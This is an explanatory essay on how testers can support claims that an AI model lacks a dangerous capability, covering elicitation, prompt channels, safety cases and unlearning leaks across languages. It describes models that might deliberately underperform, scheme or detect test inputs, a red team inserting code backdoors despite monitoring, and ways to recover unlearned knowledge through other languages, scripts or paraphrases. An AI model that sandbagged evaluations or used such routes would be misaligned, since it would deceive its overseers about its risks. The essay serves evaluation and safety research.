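# Sampling the Input Space When Certifying That an AI Model Lacks a Capability

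## What it means to say a model lacks a capability

A claim of absence is a statement that an AI model cannot do a named task, or does it less often than a stated rate, under stated conditions. Developers make such claims before they release a model, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test for the same capabilities. Most of these tasks could contribute to serious harm, for instance breaking into well-defended computer systems or guiding an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The evidence comes mainly from evaluations, in which testers give the model a set of tasks and grade its output.

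Testers can never try more than a tiny fraction of the prompts users might enter. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of only twenty tokens. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but there are still more sensible ones than a tester could run, and many models also accept images and long conversations.

The word "capability" has more than one meaning in this literature. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a study of moving skills from one model to another, counts a capability as present when the model's average score over a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline, even with small changes of wording. That average is useful to a buyer, but it is the wrong measure for safety, because a model that fails under 99 phrasings and succeeds under the hundredth can do the task for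 anyone who has the hundredth. For a safety claim, a capability is anything a model can do under at least one way of asking, whether or not it does so by default.

Whether a capability is dangerous is a separate question, and the answer depends on who is using the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. The same model may weaken such a constraint for a trained biologist with a laboratory but not for a novice without one.

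### Three reasons for a failed answer

Suppose a tester asks a model a chemistry question and gets no correct answer. The model may be unable to do the chemistry, or it may be able to but decline because its developer trained it to refuse such questions or put a filter in front of it. It may also have the ability, but the tester's way of asking did not bring it out. All three cases score zero, but they call for different responses. A model that cannot do a dangerous task needs no safeguard against that task, while one that declines is only as safe as its safeguard. If the tester asked badly, the developer may release a model with a dangerous ability that nobody has noticed.

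Telling refusal from inability is easier, at least for a developer, who can run the same tests on a version of the model without the safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an analysis from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues for testing models both with and without safeguards and publishing both sets of results. The first set shows whether the safeguards work, and the second shows how much risk would follow if somebody bypassed them.

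Poor elicitation is harder to spot. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model to show its best performance, through better prompts, tools, repeated tries, and further training. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) gives a harmless example of what plain prompts can miss. Ordinary storytelling and problem-solving prompts did not bring out a type of solution the paper calls "non-causal" in the three models it studied. In 90 separate trials that asked for such solutions outright, the models produced them in 80 to 87% of trials. This part of the study was exploratory, so the percentages are rough, but they are enough to show that the models could produce such solutions.

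The gap can be just as wide in a dangerous field. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from CyberSecEval 2, a set of software-security tasks. In the first published results, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. A project called Naptime then put the same model inside a new scaffold, a program that structures the model's work and gives it tools. With this scaffold, the model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it had several attempts. Anyone who had stopped at the first result would have reported that the model was close to unable to exploit these flaws. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that on some tasks differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites that finding and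 concludes that a claim about capabilities that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration.

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step. It judged that there was a low risk that the evaluations had substantially failed to draw out the model's capabilities.

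A model may also fail by chance on a problem that it usually solves. For this reason, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) does not treat an isolated error in formal mathematics as evidence of weak mathematical reasoning, and looks instead for repeated failures on problems of similar structure.

It can be hard to tell whether further training brings out an ability a model already had or gives it a new one. A model that knows no chemistry will learn some from enough training on chemistry textbooks, and nobody would say it had the capability all along. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls a capability latent if prompting, or steering the model's internal activity, can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. But safety testers often count some training as elicitation, since an attacker with access to the model could do it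 too. A claim that a model "cannot" do something therefore has a fixed meaning only if it specifies how much help the model may have.

### One question through six channels

A channel is one way of giving a model a task and receiving its answer. The task might be a homework question that asks how many grams of carbon dioxide form when 16 grams of methane burn completely. Sixteen grams of methane is one mole, and each molecule of methane yields one molecule of carbon dioxide, so the answer is the weight of one mole of carbon dioxide, which is 44 grams.

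Any leading model can easily answer this question in English. The chemistry is identical in Telugu, a language of southern India, but most models have seen far less Telugu than English in training, and they must both understand the question and reply in the weaker language. Base64, a standard code for writing data in letters, digits and a few symbols, turns "How many" into SG93IG1hbnk=. The model must decode the whole question before it can calculate anything, and a single wrong character may change 16 grams to another number.

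The question can also appear in a code comment, a line of explanation inside a program, above a function that the model has to complete. The model then answers by writing working code that returns 44. If the question is in a photograph of a worksheet, the model first has to read the handwriting, including the small 4 in CH₄. The user might also spread the question over ten turns, asking first for the formula of methane, then for the weight of one mole, and so on until the last question needs only a multiplication.

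A model that fails on the photograph may have failed at the chemistry or at reading the handwriting. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, separates the two by measuring both natural and intrinsic capability. Natural capability is the model's success rate when it must do every step itself, and intrinsic capability is its success rate when testers supply correct results for the steps before the one being tested. Here the tester would give the model a correct transcription of the worksheet. If the model now answers 44, it failed earlier because it misread the handwriting. Intrinsic capability matters more for a claim that the model lacks a capability, because a person who wants the answer can type out the worksheet without help.

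The ten-turn version may instead overstate what the model can do alone, because a user who splits the problem into the right steps has done part of the thinking. A success shows what the model can do with that user's help, which may still be the right thing to measure if real users are likely to know the steps too.

The model's reply also comes through the channel, which can cause grading errors. A grader who cannot read Telugu may mark a right answer wrong, and an automatic marker that searches for "44" will miss a reply in Base64. If the question is harmful rather than homework, the channel may also change whether the model declines to answer, even when its knowledge is the same.

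### What successes and failures prove

Suppose P is the set of ways of asking that matter, and s(p) is the rate at which the model succeeds when asked in way p. The capability is present if s(p) reaches some level τ for at least one p in P, and absent if s(p) stays below τ for every p in P. A tester can establish presence by finding one p that reaches τ, but absence is a claim about all of P, and a test run covers only a few of its members. Fifty failures in English show nothing about the same request in Telugu unless there is a further reason to think that success rates in the two languages are related.

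Two hypothetical models show why a test score alone can't establish whether a model has a capability. The first is a look-up table that holds only the correct answers to the test items, so it scores 100% but can do nothing outside the test. The second contains a switch that detects inputs from the test set, which make up a tiny fraction of all possible inputs. The switch sends those inputs to a component that returns failing answers and sends everything else to the full model, so the system scores zero even though it has the dangerous ability.

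Any list of inputs and outputs is compatible with any behaviour on inputs outside the list. The look-up table and the switch illustrate this, even though nobody believes that current models are built that way. A tester who dismisses these examples is relying on beliefs about how models learn and generalise. Those beliefs may well be sound, but they are part of the tester's argument and did not come from the test results.

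The look-up table also weakens the asymmetry, because it shows that success needs interpreting too. Barnett and Thiergart call a completed task conclusive proof of the capability, but add that a model's 60% on a set of security questions predicts its score on similar questions better than it predicts its performance in the field. How much a success proves depends on the task. A model that finds an exploitable flaw in real software has done the real task, whatever method it used. A correct answer to an exam question is only a stand-in for some larger skill, and the model may have memorised it.

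Limits on what the tester can distinguish lead to the same asymmetry. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes both testers and models by the distinctions they can draw between inputs. If the model cannot distinguish two inputs that the tester can, it must answer both in the same way, and a tester who tries both and expects different replies will see the failure. If the model draws every distinction the tester draws, and more, it can answer as though the extra ones did not exist, and its replies will not reveal them. Passing such tests therefore establishes a minimum for the model's ability to distinguish inputs, but not a maximum. The proof covers only this ability, which is necessary for a task but not sufficient. Still, Mahran concludes that a safety argument based on behaviour alone has to assume the model's cooperation, an assumption that fails if the model deliberately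 underperforms.

### Why developers claim absence all the same

Developers have built their safety rules around capability thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the protections each would require, and committed the company to pause if it could not put those protections in place in time. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most direct rule, which accepts a finding that capabilities are absent in place of safeguards. If the assessment indicates that a model has reached none of the listed levels, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment, on the ground that the model "should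 not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm.

Claims that a model lacks a capability also appear in arguments about models that are already powerful. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends a strong argument that AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets will not carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. It lists assessments demonstrating that the models "lack the ability" to carry out irreversible sabotage as a likely part of that argument.

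Regulators have taken up the same approach. According to GovAI, company frameworks are part of the basis for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Signatories of the EU's code of practice must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, minimise under-elicitation, and match what potential misusers could do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

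Apollo Research (2024), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, calls the resulting problem the "evals gap". High-stakes decisions depend on evaluations, but there are too few good ones to reliably identify what existing and near-future models can do. Apollo Research compares this to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer what it should decline. Developers search for jailbreaks at length before a release, and users then find one within hours or days. Apollo Research thinks that more people, money and time can close the gap.

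A developer that cannot show that a model lacks a capability can act as if the model has it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* records that the company has done so out of caution, without direct evidence that a model had crossed a threshold. This precaution can be very burdensome. In August 2026 OpenAI determined that its Astra models *may* have a critical level of cyber capability, and applied its strictest security rules to them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused, and that the company's new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored. OpenAI could have avoided much of this with a well-founded claim that the models lacked the capability. Such claims are getting harder to make. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had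 not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and needed more subjective assessments than it would like.

### Lower bounds only, or a bound with conditions

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations can set lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. They say testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out a model's best performance. New scaffolds, more training or a new way of interacting may later turn failure into success, as Naptime did. It is also unsafe to take comfort from a model's failures on separate tests of the parts of a dangerous skill, because models can learn from material in the prompt. A model that narrowly fails every part might pick up what it lacks along the way. In their view, more thorough testing of the same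 kind would not remove these difficulties.

OpenAI accepts much of this and treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. But it also holds that failing some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, though passing them does not establish that it has. That makes sense if the test is much easier than the dangerous task. A model that cannot balance a chemical equation, for example, is unlikely to be able to plan a synthesis. Barnett and Thiergart's point about learning from the prompt is a stronger objection to relying on a narrow failure than to relying on a wide failure on the easy test after serious elicitation. However, "serious" is a judgement, and Apollo Research concedes that it has no principled way to quantify how hard testers have tried. Apollo Research also notes that absence of evidence is *some* evidence of absence, and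 testers can use statistics to calculate how high the success rate could plausibly still be after a run of failures, though only for the kinds of prompt they sampled.

The more promising approach is to make a weaker claim, which Barnett and Thiergart themselves allow for. For misuse by people, testers need to find only what attackers could get the model to do, which may be much less than everything it could do. If the testers are better at elicitation than the attackers, their failure to elicit a capability is evidence that attackers would fail too. Testers may well have advantages, such as versions of the model without safety training or the freedom to train it for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart consider it feasible in principle to out-elicit attackers but think that current evaluations fall short, especially against well-resourced states.

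Google's framework calls for conservative evaluations because other actors may put significantly more effort into elicitation than Google puts into assessing risk. It makes an exception for the automation of AI research. Google does not expect any other group to try significantly harder at this than it does, so it can use its own progress as evidence of what the model can do.

Such a bound applies to a specified adversary with specified means, and it can stop holding. If the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leak, attackers are in nearly the same position as the testers. The bound also does not cover a model acting on its own, which, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, might use abilities that no human tester had managed to bring out.

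## Fixing the claim before testing

A statement such as "the model cannot help with cyberattacks" is too vague to test. It does not specify the attack, the attacker or how hard the attacker may try, so a developer could defend it against almost any result. Testers can check a claim that a model lacks a capability only after they fix the task and what counts as success, the user and their skill, the effort that user can spend, the channels they can use, the success rate that would matter, and the confidence required.

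### Rewriting a vague claim

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, narrow "cyberattacks" to a combination of an attacker, a method and a target. One of their examples is a person with some technical training but little knowledge of security who looks for and exploits flaws in critical national infrastructure. Success must also be defined so that a marker can judge it without guesswork. In this example, success could mean writing a program that gains unauthorised access to a test copy of a water utility's software.

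The claim also has to specify the user's skill and resources. Goemans and colleagues give their "technical non-expert" up to $1,000 and several weeks. A well-resourced state may spend up to $1 billion and several years on an operation, and can train the model on private data. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes users by their technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time, and finds that developers often leave such assumptions implicit. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one framework that ties elicitation effort to the resources of likely attackers without specifying those resources.

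The more attempts a user can make, the lower the success rate per attempt must be. Suppose a non-expert can make 200 attempts, each with the same independent chance of success. If the model fails 99% of the time, the probability of at least one success is still 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. To keep that probability below 5%, the success rate per attempt must be at most about 1 in 4,000.

The channels could be English and nine other languages, typed text and screenshots, and conversations of up to fifty turns. The limit of 1 in 4,000 should apply to each channel separately, because an average could hide a language in which the model often succeeds. Finally, the required confidence, say 95%, depends on how costly a wrong claim would be. The rewritten claim is:

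> Using this version of the model without safeguards, a technical non-expert with $1,000, four weeks and 200 attempts will get a working exploit against the test software in fewer than 1 in 4,000 attempts, in every listed channel, at 95% confidence.

Testers now know what would refute this claim, though it may still be false and may take a lot of resources to test. The claim also replaces "cannot" with a rate they can estimate. In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2025) point out that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already relies on a theory of what capability means. Writing out the six parts makes much of that theory explicit.

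Researchers disagree about whether to put a number on the overall risk. Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative threshold because they think a number would suggest more rigour than current methods can deliver. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) use a number in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, in an example where a fictional robotics company wants an AI agent to write its code. They claim that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. They define unacceptable harm as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The claim covers every model version, scaffold and set of permissions the company uses in that period.

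They allot half of the 1 in 10,000 to human malice, a quarter to mistakes, and a quarter to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. They concede that they did not derive the 1 in 10,000 from anything. It is also a chance of harm, while the cyberattack claim gives a success rate per attempt. To convert that rate into a chance of harm, a developer would need to know how many people will try and how often a success leads to damage.

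Testers should write the claim down before they see the results. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly. Zhang compares fixing the adversary in advance to the analysis plans that medical researchers write before a trial. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) proposes a thirteen-part declaration, which the evaluator completes before opening the final test set. The declaration includes the minimum sample, the uncertainty requirement and any weaker claim to fall back on. The evaluator must also hold back the kind of unit the claim is about, so a claim about wording templates requires holding back whole templates rather than single questions. By the same logic, a claim about languages in general needs whole languages that the testers did not use while developing their prompts.

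### Proxy tasks and bounding adversaries

Even the rewritten claim is about test software, since testers can't attack a real water utility. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides the reasoning from test results to real-world risk into four steps. The developer chooses a risk metric, builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous task or contains easier parts of it, elicits the model's best performance on the proxy, and extrapolates from that performance to an upper limit on the risk.

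In Redwood Research's example, the metric depends on how many backdoors, or hidden ways in, a model inserts into a company's code. The proxy task is a set of programming problems in which the model tries to insert backdoors despite monitoring. People playing the attacker (a red team) prompt the model to carry out promising attacks. The researchers then use statistics and game theory to estimate the metric cautiously for real use.

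The red team serves as a "bounding adversary", which means it must be at least as dangerous as the person it stands in for. To check this, Redwood Research suggests comparing labour and skill. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might use the model, and each contractor is likely to be more skilled than they are. The accuracy of this comparison is limited by how much the developer knows about the attackers.

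The proxy task can mislead evaluators even if the red team is excellent. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that success at the proxy must be *necessary* for success at the dangerous task. For example, a user could exploit a software flaw that somebody else has published, so a model that fails every test of finding new flaws might still help that user.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) treats the same problem formally. A test is sound if every output that passes it also meets the real goal, and complete if every output that meets the goal also passes the test. Passing a sound test shows that the model can meet the goal, but a claim that it can't requires a complete test. If a model that runs deterministically fails a complete test on every permitted input up to a given length, within a given work budget, it cannot meet the goal within those limits. Because this condition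 covers every permitted input, testers still face the problem of sampling even with a test that matches the goal exactly.

Testers can at least check whether results on a proxy task predict results on other tasks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring how similar tasks are along several dimensions, then checking whether results on one safe task predict results on similar ones. This would expose a bad proxy, but testers would still have to extrapolate from the safe tasks to the dangerous one.

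### When the weights are public

Redwood Research's comparison of labour and skill assumes that the model and its surroundings stay fixed. That assumption fails if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then retrain the model or build new tools around it for years. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could produce a bounding adversary for "the entirety of the ML research community". It proposes forecasting improvements in elicitation and repeating the tests as methods advance. These remedies work best while the model stays on the developer's own servers, because the developer cannot recall a published model if a later test reveals a danger.

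Publishing a model's weights also weakens the link between a user's skill and the effort behind an attack. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers. But once one of these attackers has made a harmful version, it can spread to many others. A novice who obtains a copy benefits from work that only an expert could have done, so a claim limited to novices with $1,000 may fail even though it describes novices correctly. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers of open-weight models should set the capability levels that trigger action more conservatively.

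*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's assessment of its open-weight gpt-oss models, assumes a strong attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the ability to collect data on harmful tasks, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. The attacker cannot train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI then used its own most effective reinforcement learning methods to make the model as capable as it could in dangerous fields.

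This is a far more demanding test than prompting the released model, and readers can see whom it covers. The bound will still become outdated, because the same budget will buy more as computing gets cheaper and researchers publish better methods. The results also did not support a simple claim that the capability was absent. According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities to those already available.

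### Inability arguments and their assumptions

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. In a safety case for an AI system, an inability argument is that the system could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards. A control argument is that safeguards would stop the system even if it could do the harmful thing.

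Goemans and colleagues build their case as a tree, starting with a broad claim about cyber risk and dividing it into narrower claims until each is specific enough for a test result to support. At one point they replace "the model cannot help find flaws in infrastructure" with "the model fails these security exercises". Each such step needs a side-claim, in this case that the exercises represent the real task. They also record defeaters, which are reasons a claim might not hold despite the evidence.

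The evidence may be direct or indirect. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) applies this distinction to a model that might manipulate people. A direct test measures whether the model can manipulate people, and needs human participants to be realistic. An indirect test measures a skill that manipulation supposedly requires. Indirect tests are often easier to run, but they depend on that skill being necessary.

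Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, list four assumptions behind inability arguments:

- The developer has identified every capability that could lead to the harm.
- The tests cover all those capabilities, or failure on the existing tests strongly predicts failure on the missing ones.
- The tasks are realistic enough to predict behaviour in use.
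- Elicitation comes close to the model's best performance, or the developer knows how to extrapolate to it.

There appears to be no agreed procedure for showing that the list of capabilities is complete. The six parts of the claim make these assumptions easier to check but do not show that they are true. A developer can specify the user and budget exactly and still overlook a route to the harm.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify such assumptions, and to have outside experts review the justifications. They think development should stop if the justifications are inadequate, even when no test has found a danger. They are again most doubtful about a model acting on its own, which may find ways to cause harm that no human considered.

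Goemans and colleagues' template would not fully meet that standard because it leaves some side-claims unsupported, including the claim that it has identified every key source of weak elicitation. They accept that parts of the argument may prove false, but expect even imperfect safety cases to make developers reason more rigorously and to show where people disagree. Those benefits are a good reason to write such a case, but a weaker reason to rely on it when the possible harm is severe.

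### What reviewers found in DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming. It reasoned that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances that it can act on. DeepMind's tests suggested that the model fell short. Six outside reviewers, including Barrett and Bloomfield, spent about four person-months on the case and published their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised the unusual clarity of DeepMind's argument but could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research.

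The reviewers' most basic complaint was that DeepMind had not stated its claim precisely. The case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The headline claim covered any severe harm from a misaligned model, but the argument covered only scheming. It was also unclear whether "the model" included tools and memory, and whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which had about 185,000 employees.

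The reviewers also disputed that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Neither incident required stealth. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but the CrowdStrike update caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. A model with access to a similar update system might therefore cause severe harm without the ability that DeepMind tested.

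The tests provided less evidence than their number suggested. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests checked essentially the same thing: whether the model would realise it had to change a configuration file to complete its task. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. The reviewers judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model lacked the tested behaviours, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that matter in deployment.

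Several objections remained unresolved, including some DeepMind had raised itself. Better scaffolds might improve the results, or the model might have deliberately underperformed. DeepMind did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable. It expected the case to cover immediate successors for up to four months, although developers are trying to improve planning and awareness because these make models more useful.

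Most of these faults could affect any claim of absence, though some are specific to scheming, especially the comparison between oversight of AI systems and oversight of human employees. A developer that tests a model's knowledge of chemistry can also leave the harm undefined, count near-identical questions as separate evidence, test the model without the tools its users will have, or set no clear conditions for the claim to expire. The model could also distort those tests by deliberately underperforming.

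In their later work on the fictional robotics company, Barrett and colleagues started from DeepMind's inability argument but decided that a future version should drop it and would rely instead on checking the agent's code and on physical controls that stop a robot from causing harm. A company that runs the agent on its own systems can do this, but a developer that publishes its model's weights mostly cannot, because it has no control over how other people use them.

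## Testing across languages, scripts and paraphrases

Rewording a request without changing its meaning can change whether a model succeeds at it. In an extreme example, *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) tested π0.5, a model that turns written instructions into robot movements, with 50 attempts for each phrase. The model succeeded every time with "fire up the stove" but only 6% of the time with "turn on the stove". A tester who tried only the second, more natural phrase would have concluded that the model could barely operate a stove.

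The effect of paraphrasing is usually smaller. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing school science questions lowered the accuracy of two small language models by 6 to 10 percentage points. Rewording can also change individual answers without changing the average. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), it changed 8 to 23% of the answers that four models gave about images of tissue, but their average accuracy stayed about the same because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones.

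*The Wording Effect* (2026) reports a model's best accuracy across different phrasings, alongside its worst accuracy and the usual single-phrasing score. The best accuracy suits a claim of absence better than the average does, but guessing can inflate it on multiple-choice tests. A model that guesses at random each time among four options has a 94% chance of answering a question correctly at least once in ten phrasings (1 − 0.75¹⁰).

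### Reading, recalling and answering

To answer a question in Turkish, a model has to interpret the question, retrieve the fact, and express it in Turkish. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) partly separated these steps in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*. They taught Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, facts about invented authors in English, then asked about them in English and four other languages. The model scored 93 out of 100 in English and 11 in German.

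When the researchers told the model to answer the German questions in English, its score rose by 61 points. It had understood most of the German questions and could recall the facts, but it could not express them in German. With Chinese, Russian and Turkish questions, the same instruction added 27 to 30 points, which left the model well below its English score, so some of the loss in those languages must have come from misreading the question or failing to recall the fact.

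A user can ask in one language and read the answer in another, so a tester who requires both the question and the answer to be in Turkish may underestimate what the model would tell that user.

### Facts available in one language only

Models also recall some facts better in the language they learned them in. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) gives the example "When was Kreeda Bharti established?", a question whose answer comes from a Wikipedia article that exists only in Hindi. A model that fails this question in English may still answer it correctly in Hindi.

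How knowledge carries over between languages is hard to study in ordinary models, because nobody knows exactly which facts were in their training data in which language. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) avoids this problem by training models on invented facts that appear a known number of times. Most of the benefit of training on a fact in one language did not carry over to another. Models with 7 billion weights did somewhat better than models with 360 million, but still missed the large majority of the possible benefit. The study also trained models on two copies of English that differed only in their tokens, and in that test the larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

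*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed every Persian mention of certain entities from a model's further training data, so that the model could learn about them only in English. The model's transfer score in Persian was 39.9%, compared with about 26% for no transfer, so some of the English knowledge was available in Persian but most was not.

Differences in script seem to be a large part of the problem. According to *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026), models that reason before answering were 13% less accurate when the question used a different script from the fact's original language. Starting the model's reasoning with the name in its original script improved accuracy most on these questions. For instance, a model asked in English about a Serbian monastery may know about the monastery but fail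 to connect the English spelling of its name with the Serbian one.

*Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps* questions whether such gaps always mean that the model can access the knowledge in only one language. If that were so, its answers in other languages should be consistently off. If the answers instead scatter around the right one, the model has some access to the fact, and repeated tries may elicit it. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) offers practical support, finding that trying several languages when answering improved factual recall in every model it evaluated. Testers can also use this form of elicitation, which takes little effort.

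Part of the measured gap between languages also comes from scoring. Many tests measure the probability a model assigns to one fixed wording of each answer, and that wording may be less natural in one language than in another. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) instead scored the best of several paraphrases, which narrowed the gap by 1.5 to 2.5 points on a set of science questions and by 0.3 to 1.2 points on a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts.

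All these studies concern facts. There is much less evidence about skills, such as whether a model that can exploit a software flaw when asked in English can also do it when asked in Korean.

### A test in 174 languages and scripts

*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of access across languages. It investigates whether unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, leaves knowledge removed in one language available in others. If it does, a developer could unlearn a dangerous subject in English and claim that the model no longer knew it, even though the knowledge was still available in another language.

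The researchers used three small models, Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained a separate version of each model in each of 27 languages, 81 in all, on questions and answers about invented authors. They then applied three unlearning methods to each version, in the language it was trained in, to remove a tenth of the facts. For comparison, they also trained versions without those facts. They tested the models in 174 combinations of language and script, covering 18 scripts and many languages with little training data.

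Their main measure is the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. The share of access that remains after unlearning is:

R = (p_unlearned − p_never) / (p_taught − p_never)

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90 after being taught a fact and 0.30 after unlearning it, while a model that never saw the fact gives that answer 0.10. Then R is 0.20/0.80, or 25%, so unlearning removed 75% of the access. Skow and colleagues selected the first saved version of each model that had lost at least 95% of its access in the training language. A tester who worked only in that language would have judged the unlearning successful.

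The study varied the question and answer languages separately. Teaching raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 on average when both were in the teaching language. The gain was 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and 0.09 when both were. Changing the answer language therefore caused much of the loss, as in Xiang and colleagues' experiment. The 0.09 may understate what the model knew, because the study counted only one translation of each answer as correct.

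The table gives Skow and colleagues' results for unlearning, averaged over models and languages.

| Measure | RMU | SimNPO | GradDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed in training language | 100.2% | 97.2% | 99.7% |
| Removed with question in another language | 91.1% | 91.0% | 96.4% |
| Removed with question and answer in another language | 63.5% | 81.8% | 110.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removed | 18.0% | 30.0% | 71.1% |
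| Access left in worst language | 75.4% | 49.2% | 26.2% |

RMU removed essentially all access in the training language, but only 18% of the other languages lost at least 90% of their access, and the least affected language kept about 75%. GradDiff removed more, but its 110.5% removal was more than necessary because it pushed correct answers below the level of a model that had never learned them.

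The languages with the most remaining access were sometimes common ones. For RMU, the worst language was Russian in 27 of the 70 models compared, English in 10 and Arabic in 6. Testers who looked for leaks only in languages with little training data would have missed many of these cases.

The leaks also appeared in text the models wrote. Skow and colleagues took models that had learned the facts in six languages and unlearned them in English only. Across the six languages, 55% of answers still revealed the full fact. Unlearning in all six languages reduced this to 14%, but gibberish rose from 3% to 17% of answers. Because of this damage, the researchers also developed COVER, which chooses a few languages to unlearn in.

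### Hindi in two scripts, and 25 kinds of paraphrase

Many Hindi speakers type in Roman letters instead of Devanagari, the usual Hindi script. Skow and colleagues made a model unlearn facts using Hindi questions in Roman letters, then asked it the same questions in both scripts. For a question about which genre an author mainly writes in, the probability of the correct answer in Roman letters fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. In Devanagari it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955, so the model still had nearly full access to the fact.

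The same pattern held across 318 facts and 16 training runs. Unlearning suppressed the answers far more when the test questions used the same script as the unlearning. The difference was 6.05 for SimNPO and 8.26 for RMU on a logarithmic scale, where 6 means the likelihood is about 400 times lower. The answers were always in Devanagari, so the script of the question alone caused the difference.

The researchers used 25 types of paraphrase, one of which leaves the question unchanged as a control. The other 24 include changes to word order, synonyms, the passive voice, and modal verbs such as "can" or "might". In one English example about an author born in Baku, the correct answer had a probability after unlearning of 0.827 when the request began with "Tell me" and 0.621 when a reordered version began with "What is".

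They then ranked nine of the types by how often each gave the correct answer a higher probability than another type did for the same question. Changes to modal verbs came first in all three model families and won 67.6% of comparisons after unlearning with SimNPO. These changes had already won 77.7% before unlearning, so the result does not show that they are especially good at getting around it. The result also rests on only 28 questions, and a ranking gives little information about how much knowledge any of the wordings recovers.

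### Where other unlearning studies agree

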